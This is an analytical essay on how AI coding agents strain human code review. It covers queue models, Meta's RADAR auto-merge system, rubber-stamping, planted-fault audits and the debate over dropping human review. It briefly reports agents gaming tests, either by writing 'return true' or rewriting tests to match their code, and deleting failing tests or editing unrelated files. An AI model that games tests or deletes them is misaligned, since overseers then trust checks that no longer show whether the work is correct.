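*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change at Meta contained 105.9% more lines than a year earlier, and that each developer submitted 51% more changes a month. Together, these figures suggest about three times as much code per developer to review. The paper attributes more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't say by how much. Some large groups had thousands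 of changes waiting.

Other studies show the same gap between code written and software released, but they don't isolate review as the cause. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%, and attributes the gap to human bottlenecks in later steps. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the testing company CircleCI saw activity rise by 59% across 28 million automated build and test runs, while activity on the main branch fell by 7% for the median team. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, a five-year low, so some code was stuck before review could have delayed it.

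The largest figures come from companies with products to sell. Faros AI, an analytics vendor cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), reported that median time in review rose by 441.5% between each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. That increase is about eight times Chen and Stratton's estimate for time to approval. However, comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between them.

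A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, has a similar problem because its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI code reviewer. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% of the 377 respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and that half had seen pull requests per developer rise by at least 25%. These answers may still be accurate, but the sponsorship is a reason to rely on Chen and Stratton instead.

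Open-source projects may be different. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But reviews changed in the same way in repositories without agents, so agents were probably not the cause. Volunteers can leave a pull request waiting or approve it with little scrutiny, whereas a firm that pays for engineering analytics probably watches its reviews more closely.

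### What reviewers say has changed

Records show how long a review took but not how the reviewer experienced it. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of the company's active reviewers in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses, a response rate of 9%.

Most questions went to only part of the sample. The finding that 71% had shifted toward design and intent, for example, comes from 322 people. Between 242 and 317 people compared each of the following problems with the time before AI-assisted coding:

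| Problem during review | Now more common | Now less common |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The code ignored architectural or stylistic conventions | 33% | 34% |
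| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row is surprising given the second. Awan's data point the same way, since descriptions in that study grew by 76.8% after agents arrived. Agents seem to have fixed missing descriptions but not authors' poor understanding of their own changes. One interviewee recalled asking an author why the code didn't do something and being told that the AI had done it that way.

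The row on architecture should reassure people a little, although it combines architecture with style. Reviewers don't think agents break conventions more often than people did, but they have more code to review and feel more rushed. Fifty-six percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and the same share felt more drained by reviewing than before. Only 22% said keeping up had become easier.

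Forty-four percent of respondents also said that authors now discuss design with them less before submitting, while 20% disagreed. Interviewees explained that an agent can build a prototype so quickly that nobody bothers to discuss the design first.

The interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and authors who ignored comments, while the survey found both had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads may run into these problems more often. If so, a company-wide average will understate the difficulty for the few people who review most, and a team's API owner is likely to be one of them.

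### AI reviewers haven't shortened the queue

Of the surveyed developers who had used AI review, 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. But they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than developers who hadn't used it.

Most likely, overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, in which case the tool isn't causing the difficulty. A survey taken at one time can't show what their queues would have been like without AI. But 82% of respondents had already used AI for review, so low adoption can't explain why the queue remains. Chen and Stratton's firms are similar. According to Woodruff, 79.1% had adopted AI review tools, and people still did most of the reviewing.

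Jellyfish reports that its developers who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot shipped about twice as many pull requests as its other developers, but their median pull request took 17.8 hours from start to finish, compared with 5.5 hours for the others. The company thinks the extra pull requests were competing for the same human reviewers. Developers chose whether to use the tool, so the comparison is only suggestive.

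### Why a small increase can cause a long wait

Suppose a team can review 50 changes a week. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to the end of the review, measured in weeks, is:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

To derive this, let W be the mean time, in weeks, that a change stays open. If 40 changes arrive each week, an average of 40W are open at any moment. A new change waits for those to be reviewed and then for its own review, and each review takes 1/50 of a week. So W = (40W + 1) / 50, which gives W = 1 / (50 − 40), or a tenth of a week.

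| Arrivals a week | Mean time, in working days | Changes open on average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 45 | 1 | 9 |
| 48 | 2.5 | 24 |
| 49 | 5 | 49 |

When arrivals rise 20%, from 40 changes a week to 48, the wait becomes five times as long because spare capacity falls from ten reviews a week to two. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday can't save that time for Thursday, when six changes arrive at once. A team with almost no spare capacity is still reviewing those six when the next batch arrives, whereas a team with plenty would have caught up by Friday.

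In the model, changes arrive independently at random, and review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. One reviewer, or a team working as one, takes changes in order. The average rates stay constant, nobody gives up waiting, and arrivals stay below capacity. Most of these assumptions fail in real queues. If every review took the same time, the mean at 48 arrivals would be 1.3 days instead of 2.5. Agents that submit changes in batches would raise it. A queue this close to capacity also takes many months to reach its average, so a team may notice no problem in the first few weeks.

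At 55 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by five each week, so it has no stable average. After three months, about 65 changes are waiting.

"Arrivals" has to include changes that come back after revision. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found 11.8% more review rounds for AI-generated code. With the same number of pull requests, that increase would take a team from 40 reviews a week to about 45 and nearly double the wait, from half a day to almost a full day.

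### How much routing helps

Routing shortens the queue by sending only some changes to a careful design review. If a team produces 100 changes a week and a design review takes 45 minutes, reviewing them all takes 75 hours. If the triggers select 15, design review takes 11.25 hours. Giving each of the other 85 an ordinary 15-minute review adds 21.25 hours, or about two hours if reviewers read only one in ten, as in `parcel`'s policy.

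Setting aside exactly 11.25 hours a week would be too little, because capacity would only equal arrivals and the queue would never stabilize. With 15 hours, the team could do 20 design reviews a week, and by the formula the average change would be finished in a day. If the triggers are a little too broad and select 19 changes a week instead of 15, that average rises to a week.

Fifteen hours is also too much for most individuals. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spends six to ten hours a week on all reviewing. If two people split the work at 7.5 hours each and each covers a separate half of the system, the mean time is two days. If either can take any change, it drops to about 1.1 days, because neither sits idle while changes wait for the other. Few teams can arrange this fully. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of the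 reviews.

Meta has taken routing further than anyone else with published results. Its system, RADAR, determines which changes can merge without human review. An agent's change must come from an approved source and get a low score from a model that predicts production incidents. A language model then reads the code and must find, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, that it contains only kinds of change classed as safe, such as removing unused code. Changes that fail any of these checks go to a human reviewer. RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them.

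These changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. Neither figure shows that automated review is as good as human review, because RADAR handles changes that Meta had already selected as low-risk. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close fell by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes, but a duration cannot fall by more than 100%. Their other figure, a 35% drop in the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review, does not have this problem.

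The incident score is the wrong filter for changes to architecture and public APIs, because a model trained to predict outages would probably rate `get_discount` as very safe. RADAR does exclude open-source code and any change that requires an additional review. A team that copies the design should apply its interface and dependency triggers before the risk score, so that a low score can't override them.

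### Which remedies reviewers prefer

Newman and colleagues asked people which strategies they had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most. For each strategy, the last column below gives the second figure as a percentage of the first, adjusted for a small difference in the number of respondents and rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Share of those who knew it |
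|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 65% |
| Authors explain the intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 70% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge | 40% | 19% | 45% |
| Management encourages review | 27% | 16% | 60% |
| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% | 35% |
| A rule blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% | 60% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
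| Review training or shared sessions | 12% | 10% | 80% |

The paper ranks strategies by the third column, which favours common ones, since nobody could choose a strategy they had never seen. Training ranks first in the last column, where a size limit scores nearly as high as self-review. That column is also biased, because people who knew only one or two strategies would naturally pick those. Self-review and explaining intent do well in both columns.

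All of this is opinion, since nobody in the study measured a queue before and after a team adopted a strategy. Newman and colleagues say that reported helpfulness isn't demonstrated effectiveness. Reviewers may rate a strategy as helpful because it gives their work to somebody else.

### What the remedies cost

The trade-offs are easier to see in a hypothetical team than in the ratings. This team gets 48 review requests a week, can complete 50 at 45 minutes each, and has a mean turnaround of 2.5 days. All the savings in the table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the trade-offs.

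| Remedy | Weekly cost | Mean time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authors spend ten minutes checking each change, which prevents six reviews | 8 author hours | 0.6 days |
| Someone who knows the code does more reviewing | 4.5 reviewer hours | 0.6 days |
| No more than ten changes may be open at once | About 7% of changes turned away | 0.5 days for the rest |
| Reviewers discuss seven designs in advance, for 20 minutes each, which prevents five reviews | 2.3 reviewer hours | 1.3 days |
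| Authors split every change in two, which adds ten minutes of reading per original change | 8 reviewer hours | The queue grows without limit |

Self-review takes eight hours of authors' time to save four and a half hours of reviewers' time, which is still worthwhile if reviewers are scarce. The risk is that the author gives the job to an agent and reads neither the change nor the result. One manager in the interviews reruns the AI reviewer after submission to see whether the author used it. This confirms that the tool ran, but asking the author a question about the change is a better test of whether they read it.

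Extra reviewer hours are the most direct remedy and the hardest to get. A new reviewer who doesn't know the system will be slow at first and will miss the design problems the team most needs to catch. Moving an experienced developer from coding to reviewing helps sooner, and it also reduces the number of changes that need review. Chen and Stratton's estimates suggest that many firms have already done this. In the survey, though, only about a third of those who had seen a team add people or hours put it among their two most helpful strategies, perhaps because the extra time soon filled up.

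A limit on open changes takes no working time, but if authors keep their agents running and hold back the results, the queue just moves to their own machines, where nobody else can see it. The limit works if an author who reaches it reviews somebody else's change, or stops to consider whether the next task is worth doing. Open-source maintainers can't make strangers review changes, so they use stricter limits. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes caps on open pull requests from people without write access to a repository, and projects that have turned off pull requests. Meta caps its agents at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on the kind of task, which at least stops a single script from flooding everybody with changes.

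Agreeing on a design early helps only when it prevents enough rework. In the example, preventing five reviews halves the wait, but preventing three would leave the team slightly worse off than before. Early agreement therefore suits changes that reviewers are likely to send back, such as a new public function or a query that crosses a service boundary, but not routine fixes. One interviewee's team deliberately does the opposite and reviews the design and the code in a single pull request, because a working prototype takes so little effort to produce. A prototype can make the discussion more concrete, but the reviewer still has to spend time reading it.

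The usual advice is to make changes smaller, but in the example this could overload the team. Each review takes a fixed amount of extra time because the reviewer has to recall what the code is for. If that takes ten minutes, splitting every change in half raises the weekly work from 36 hours to 44, more than the 37.5 the team has. If splitting added no work, the mean time for each half would fall to 1.25 days. Most teams fall somewhere between these two cases. Very large changes probably gain the most from splitting, since reviewers can't hold them in mind at all.

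Studies cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that agents' larger pull requests were less likely to be merged and met more friction in review, whichever agent wrote them. Splitting large changes may therefore make review easier, but larger changes also tend to involve harder tasks, so splitting them may help less than these findings suggest.

An easier way to make a change smaller is to leave out what nobody asked for. Removing `get_discount` from the discount fix gives the reviewer less to read and doesn't create a second review. Splitting a change is also worthwhile when it separates work that needs a design review from work that doesn't. For example, if 40 lines of an agent's 600-line pull request change a public interface, the agent can submit those lines separately. The API owner then reads only those 40 lines, and anyone can review the rest.

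## When approval becomes a formality, and how to detect it

A team can clear a long review queue in an afternoon by rubber-stamping, which means approving changes without examining them. This leaves the same record as a careful review that found nothing wrong. Reviewers usually start doing it gradually rather than by choice, reading a little less of each change as they get used to changes turning out fine.

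### How reviewers drift into it

Time pressure is the most obvious reason approval becomes a formality. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) assume that a hurried reviewer looks for a quick approval instead of checking whether the code is right. They didn't test this assumption; they tested only the usability of prototype tools, with eight people. But one observation is worrying for checklist design. Participants filled in a comment form with three empty fields meant to make them think of several solutions, but offered only one.

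Agents' changes also look trustworthy because they usually come with tidy code, a full description and passing tests. From a colleague, these suggest care, but an agent can produce all of them without understanding the task. The automated checks are also right most of the time, so relying on them seems reasonable, but they can't show whether a change like `get_discount` is right.

Responsibility for checking the change also becomes unclear. The developer who assigned the task expects the reviewer to read the diff, the reviewer assumes the developer has already read it, and both can see that an AI reviewer has commented. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how one unchecked step could affect later ones. An agent links a small interface change to the wrong issue, and the author accepts the link. Other agents then summarise the change using that issue and choose reviewers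 with the wrong expertise.

A senior colleague's name can also reassure reviewers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with random labels for the author's rank and use of AI. The AI label had no measurable effect, but the engineers rated the code as slightly better, more readable and more secure when it was labeled as the work of a principal engineer rather than one at the lowest level. Many agents submit work under their developer's name, so reviewers may overlook an agent's mistakes because of a senior developer's reputation.

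Finally, faults are rare, so even a careful reviewer seldom finds one. Suppose 5% of changes contain a design fault and the reviewer catches 70% of them. The reviewer then finds a fault in 3.5% of changes, or about one in 29. At three design reviews a week, that is an average of nearly ten weeks between finds. A reviewer who approved every change without reading it would still be right 95% of the time.

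### Automation bias in an experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, either by accepting its mistakes or by overlooking what it doesn't mention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested for it with small programs that contained planted defects. The paper analyzed 72 reviews by 29 people. In 24 reviews, the reviewer started with no existing review, in 24 with a review by ChatGPT, and in 24 with a review that listed every planted defect.

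Unaided reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted defects. Reviewers who started with ChatGPT's review also reported a median of 50%, even though ChatGPT had already listed 42% of the defects on average. If they had searched as well as the unaided reviewers and added what they found to ChatGPT's list, they could have reached about 70%. That figure is optimistic because it assumes people and ChatGPT miss different defects, but these reviewers clearly added very little. They commented on 371 distinct lines, compared with 484 for unaided reviewers, and saved no measurable time.

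On average, reviewers in the experiment kept 7.1 of the 8.8 points ChatGPT wrote. The main problem was what ChatGPT left out, since reviewers who received a complete list of the planted defects usually reported all of them. An AI reviewer that misses most design problems could therefore draw people's attention away from those problems. The experiment was small and used a 2024 model, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

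The paper suggests showing human reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends letting Copilot review the change first, so that the author can fix obvious problems before a person spends time on it. A team can do both if the author deals with the AI's comments first and the review tool hides them from the human reviewer until the reviewer has written down their own findings.

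Reports from API comparison tools and import checkers could narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way, which is another reason the checklist ends with an open question.

### Duplicated code and milder comments

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) looked for a mismatch between the quality of agents' code and reviewers' reactions to it. To measure duplication, the study used a model that represents each function as a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. A pull request's score was the highest similarity between any function it added and any function already in the project.

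Across 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. The two groups differed little on more familiar measures, such as complexity.

Huang and colleagues then ran an emotion classifier on human comments from a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' changes scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness than comments on human-written changes, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so duplicates build up without anyone objecting.

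GitHub cites this research as showing that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" agents' code, but the study didn't measure approvals or whether reviewers noticed the duplication. It measured duplication in one project and comment tone across many, so it can't show that redundant changes got the friendlier comments.

The tone may instead be neutral because many of the comments are commands to an agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compared pull requests by agents and people in the same repositories. Commands to an agent made up 26% of human comments on the agents' changes, but only 1.6% of those on the people's. An instruction to fix a failing test would probably count as neutral, and few people express anger at a program. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, practitioners even said they would be stricter with AI-written changes.

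The duplication finding is the stronger of the two and fits Ma and colleagues' experiments on reuse. The idea that reviewers approve agents' code more willingly is still a guess.

### What happened to the surgical checklist

The best-studied example of a checklist whose value may depend on how people use it comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as checking the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The surgical team confirms them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room.

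*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported the first large test of the checklist, in eight hospitals around the world. Many health systems adopted it soon afterwards. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined what happened when nearly every hospital in the province did so.

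| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65%, which could be chance |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% fell to 3.82%, which could be chance |
| Introduction | A local leader, training, and feedback on weak points | Public reporting of compliance, with no standard team training |

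Both studies compared results before and after the checklist arrived, and neither assigned it at random.

One explanation for the difference is that Ontario's surgeons didn't really use the list. Hospitals there reported at least 98% compliance, but in an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, Lucian Leape of Harvard argued that people everywhere game such figures and that the list "was not actually used". Leape also thought three months was too short for a benefit to appear, although Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer periods.

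The other explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues reply in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that far fewer than half of surgical deaths are preventable even with perfect care, and that many items on the list were already standard practice. People may also work more carefully when they know they're in a study. Haynes and colleagues couldn't rule this out, although they found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result.

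The two studies conflict less on deaths than the headline figures suggest. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The studies do conflict on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in those hospitals but had no similar drop in Ontario.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Ontario's data rule out a halving of deaths but are consistent with a reduction of up to about 20%. Later research hasn't settled the matter, and a review of 25 studies is titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

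There is good evidence that records can exaggerate how fully teams use a checklist. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared medical records with video of 45 operations at a Danish hospital. The records marked 89% of the items as done, but in the videos staff said only 47% of them aloud at the right time. Staff may have checked some of the others silently. They skipped items even though they had agreed to be filmed.

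*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a similar gap in a Belgian surgical team, where habit may have replaced attention. A code reviewer usually fills in a checklist with no colleagues listening to the answers, so a completion rate of 98% is even weaker evidence of attention in code review.

### Warning signs, and how each misleads

A team can look for signs of rubber-stamping in its review log, but every common sign has an innocent explanation, and a reviewer can avoid producing these signs without reading more carefully.

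| Sign | Innocent explanation | How it can miss a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A large change approved within minutes | The change only renames something, or the reviewer discussed the design beforehand | The change waited two days, and the reviewer then looked at it for one minute |
| Approvals without comments | The changes were good | "Looks good" counts as a comment |
| Identical checklist answers | The changes were alike, and none touched the public API | An AI tool words each answer differently |
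| Faults found after the merge | The changes were difficult, or the team monitors them well | Nobody reports an unneeded function, or the fault takes a year to matter |

Approval time is a more useful measure of review effort if the tool records when the reviewer first opened the change, because most of the time since submission is spent waiting. Even then, the reviewer may have had the change open without reading it.

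An approval without comments is especially hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the change carefully or not at all. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through. A team could do the same, but it would then get comments even on changes that nobody had read.

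Counting human comments can also overstate how much review took place, because people now give agents instructions in the review thread. A thread with six commands to Copilot may contain no judgement about the design. The count should leave out commands to agents and messages meant for build tools.

These signs are good enough for deciding where to look more closely, but they make poor targets because reviewers can meet them without reviewing carefully. If a team requires at least ten minutes per review, a reviewer in a hurry can leave the page open without reading the change.

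### Why a run of approvals proves little

A manager who sees that someone has approved 60 changes in a row may suspect rubber-stamping. With the same assumptions as before, a careful reviewer rejects 3.5% of changes and approves 96.5%. If faults turn up independently, the chance of an unbroken run of approvals is:

chance of n approvals in a row = 0.965ⁿ

The chance that a careful reviewer approves 60 changes in a row is about 12%, and for 100 changes it's about 3%. In a team of 20 careful reviewers, there is therefore a 92% chance that at least one approved all of their last 60 changes, and still a 44% chance for the last 100.

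The result also depends on the fault rate, which nobody knows. If only 2% of changes are faulty, a careful reviewer has a 24% chance of approving 100 in a row. But many reviewers also send back fault-free changes over finishing touches, as METR's maintainers did with patches their projects had already merged. A long run of approvals from such a reviewer would be more suspicious.

Rejections are also weak evidence that reviewers catch design faults. A reviewer can send back one change in five over variable names and never notice a forbidden import. To test whether reviewers catch these faults, a team needs changes with known design faults.

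### A second review of a sample

One way to find such faults is to have a second person review a random sample of approved changes. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's comments, and should have enough time to review carefully. If the two reviewers disagree about whether something is a fault, a third person decides.

This test uses real changes and can reveal kinds of fault that nobody had thought of, but it is limited by how rare faults are. If the first reviewer read nothing, a second reviewer who also catches 70% of faults would find about two in 60 approved changes on average, and would find none about 12% of the time. If the first reviewer was careful, the second would find 0.7 on average, and none about 52% of the time. A clean sample is therefore only weak evidence that the first reviewer was careful.

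To estimate what share of faults the first reviewer catches, both reviewers have to check the same changes as submitted, including those the first reviewer sends back. Suppose the second reviewer finds nine faults and the first found six of them. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is then about 67%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 93%. The estimate will also be too high if both reviewers miss the same difficult faults, which is likely if they learned the system from the same colleagues.

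Finding nine faults this way would mean reviewing about 260 changes, or nearly 200 extra hours at 45 minutes each. If changes that add to the public API or create a new dependency contain more faults, the team can save time by sampling only those.

### Planted faults

A quicker test is to put known faults into the review queue. Someone takes an ordinary agent-written change, adds one design fault, and submits it like any other. For `parcel`, the fault might be an exported function that nobody needs, or a database query in the pricing code. The fault should be one that automated checks miss, or the test will measure the tools instead of the reviewer. The reviewer gets credit only for identifying the planted fault, not for sending the change back over something else, such as a spelling mistake.

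If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, their measured catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. This interval comes from the exact binomial method, which Møller and colleagues used for some of their surgical data. Reviewers would catch 14 or more only about 2.5% of the time if their true rate were 46%, and 14 or fewer about as rarely if it were 88%. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 79%, but few teams will want to plant that many faults.

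A much smaller test can detect complete rubber-stamping. A reviewer who catches 70% of faults has a 2.7% chance of missing three in a row (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so three misses in a row are about as strong a sign as 100 consecutive approvals.

A catch rate measured with planted faults applies only to faults like the planted ones. Obvious faults will inflate the rate, so a team should copy faults that got past earlier reviews, including both easy and hard ones. It should also spread them over normal working weeks, since a rate measured on a quiet day may not hold when the review queue is long.

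Reviewers will probably read more carefully once they know that some changes contain planted faults. The detection rate measured during the test would then overstate how many faults they catch when no test is running, but the extra care is also a reason to keep the test running. If 5% of real changes are faulty, planting a fault in one of every 20 changes roughly doubles the number of faulty changes, so reviewers have less reason to expect that they'll find nothing.

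### Consent, fairness and keeping faults out of production

Planting faults means deceiving colleagues about particular changes, so they should agree to the programme in advance. The Danish surgical study is a good model. Staff and patients received spoken and written information and gave written consent, and the recording system stayed off if anyone refused. A software team can tell reviewers roughly how often it will plant faults, what it will record and who will see the results, without revealing which changes are fake. Outsiders who want to test an open-source project need its maintainers' permission first, because the test takes volunteers' time.

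Individual scores are too imprecise for decisions about pay or discipline. If one reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted faults and another catches 10, the difference could easily be chance, and the second reviewer may have had harder faults or a busier month. It's fairer to report results for the whole team and discuss each missed fault privately with the person who missed it. The team should also count these reviews as work. It should get a colleague's agreement before naming them as the author of a planted fault, because reviewers may think less of that person afterwards.

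A planted fault that reaches users would be worse than the problem the test is meant to detect. A promise to remember which changes are fake isn't enough protection. The team needs a technical block:

1. Keep a private list of planted changes, and make the merge system refuse anything on it, however many people approve.
2. Test the block with a harmless change before planting the first real fault.
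3. Run the planted code only in an isolated environment, without customers' data or access to live services.
4. Tell the reviewer as soon as they approve or reject the change, then close it and delete its branch.
5. Set a time limit, so that a planted change nobody reviews doesn't stay open where another developer or agent could copy from it.

At least two people should have access to the list, in case one is away when something goes wrong. A team that can't build a reliable block can run the test in a separate copy of the repository instead, but reviewers will then know it's a test and will probably catch more than usual.

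## Whether people should review agents' changes at all

If reviewers approve most changes without reading them, a team could stop asking for their approval. A few teams have done this and have publicly described what they do instead. Defenders of human review reply that, even if it catches few bugs, it gives every change an owner and keeps people familiar with the system.

### Building software that nobody reads

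StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, set up a small AI team in July 2025. On February 6, 2026, the company's chief technology officer published the team's rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). One rule bans people from writing code, and another reads "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

Ordinary tests weren't enough to make this work. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing `return true`, or rewrite the test to match its code. The team therefore uses scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase. It measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working imitations of the services its software depends on, such as Okta, Jira and Slack.

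McCarthy explains the method but reports no fault rates or outages, so the article doesn't show how well the method works. StrongDM bans people from reading code but reserves two jobs for them: specifying what the software should do and "systems-level correction".

The imitations cover the services that StrongDM's software calls. A careless API change would break customers' programs that call StrongDM's software, but McCarthy doesn't describe any equivalent for them. Rust's Crater tool comes closer to covering them.

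OpenAI's version is less strict. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), published on February 11, describes an internal product that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote from an empty repository. After five months it had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven. "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to," Lopopolo writes. Agents review each change and revise it until every agent reviewer approves it.

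The team relies heavily on architecture rules. Each business area has a fixed set of layers, and custom linters block any dependency that runs in the wrong direction. The linters' error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. If something still goes wrong, another change soon corrects it, since "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that merging so freely would be irresponsible in a project with few changes.

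Even so, Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. Background agents now look for code that departs from written principles and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in less than a minute. Lopopolo says nobody knows yet how the architecture of such a system will hold up over several years.

Some of the team's rules began as review comments. A team that stops reading code loses that source and discovers missing rules only through bugs or awkward changes. *Harness Engineering*, an article with nearly the same name on Martin Fowler's website, says such systems can "only go so far" in capturing developers' experience, and should direct people to where their input matters most. According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, Dex Horthy, who runs HumanLayer, argues that no amount of this engineering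 will make the approach work at scale.

The evidence on written guidance is mixed. Ghimire and Damian cite one study in which an architecture document made a model's code fit the intended design better. In another, more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly connected code, and detailed prompts didn't prevent it.

### The case for reviewing less

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) makes the broadest case against mandatory review. It argues that agents can find faults, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team informed more cheaply than human reviewers can. It also argues that requiring a person to approve agents' work creates a queue and provides only the appearance of assurance.

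The second argument is stronger, given what is known about long queues and rubber-stamping. The first relies partly on agents' high scores on SWE-bench, but maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed its tests. It also relies on AI reviewers' skill, but the best systems Pereira and colleagues tested found only about a third of the bugs, though those systems used models that are no longer current. Monperrus recommends having several independent agents review each change, because a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

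Monperrus replies that design documents, decision records and dedicated reviews protect architecture better than reading diffs does, since reviewers comment mostly on surface faults and style. That is a good answer for decisions a team knows it is making, but `get_discount` arrived inside a bug fix, and nobody would have scheduled an architecture review for it. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture choices and regulated code, so a person or tool still has to detect when a "bug fix" belongs in one of those groups.

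In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (September 2, 2026), Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, objects mainly to the timing of review. Laycock argues that teams that want to compare designs should do so before building one, and that junior engineers who need to learn should work alongside experienced ones. The team can then turn its important architectural constraints into automated checks.

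Laycock still wants people to review some changes, including fundamental architectural changes, those that cross a sensitive security boundary, and any the team isn't confident about. "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs," the article says.

This depends on the earlier conversations taking place, but Newman and colleagues' survey suggests they have become less common. A team that drops review without adding design sessions could end up with neither.

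### What defenders of review ask for

Laycock was responding to an undated article that Brian Houck wrote for DX's newsletter in mid-2026. Houck also supports automating low-risk reviews and praises Meta's RADAR system for choosing them carefully. They disagree about what a team loses when people stop reading each other's changes.

Houck cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects, while more than half of developers said they used reviews to explore alternative solutions. Reviews also teach people how the system works and why. When a program approves a change, nobody learns from it. Houck uses Margaret-Anne Storey's terms "cognitive debt" and "intent debt" for the growing gap between what a system does and what its team understands about it. The gap may not become obvious until months later, during an outage or a redesign.

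Some of these benefits are shrinking even where people still review. Half of the respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey said review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. That weakens the case for review as training, but not as a way to understand architectural constraints, such as why `pricing` must not import `storage`.

The security foundation OWASP puts more weight on accountability. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, an undated page that describes the tools of 2026, says every AI-generated change should have a human owner. A developer who has reviewed and understood the change should approve it, and an AI reviewer's approval is no substitute. OWASP warns that agents delete failing tests and edit files unrelated to the task, and that tests provide no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code.

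Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, settled its position on AI-written contributions in a vote that closed on August 28, 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight proposals, including a ban. Under the winning statement, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, but it expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted output before submitting it, and holds them responsible for the result. The statement beat its closest rival, which also called for disclosure of substantial AI use, by 203 votes to 148.

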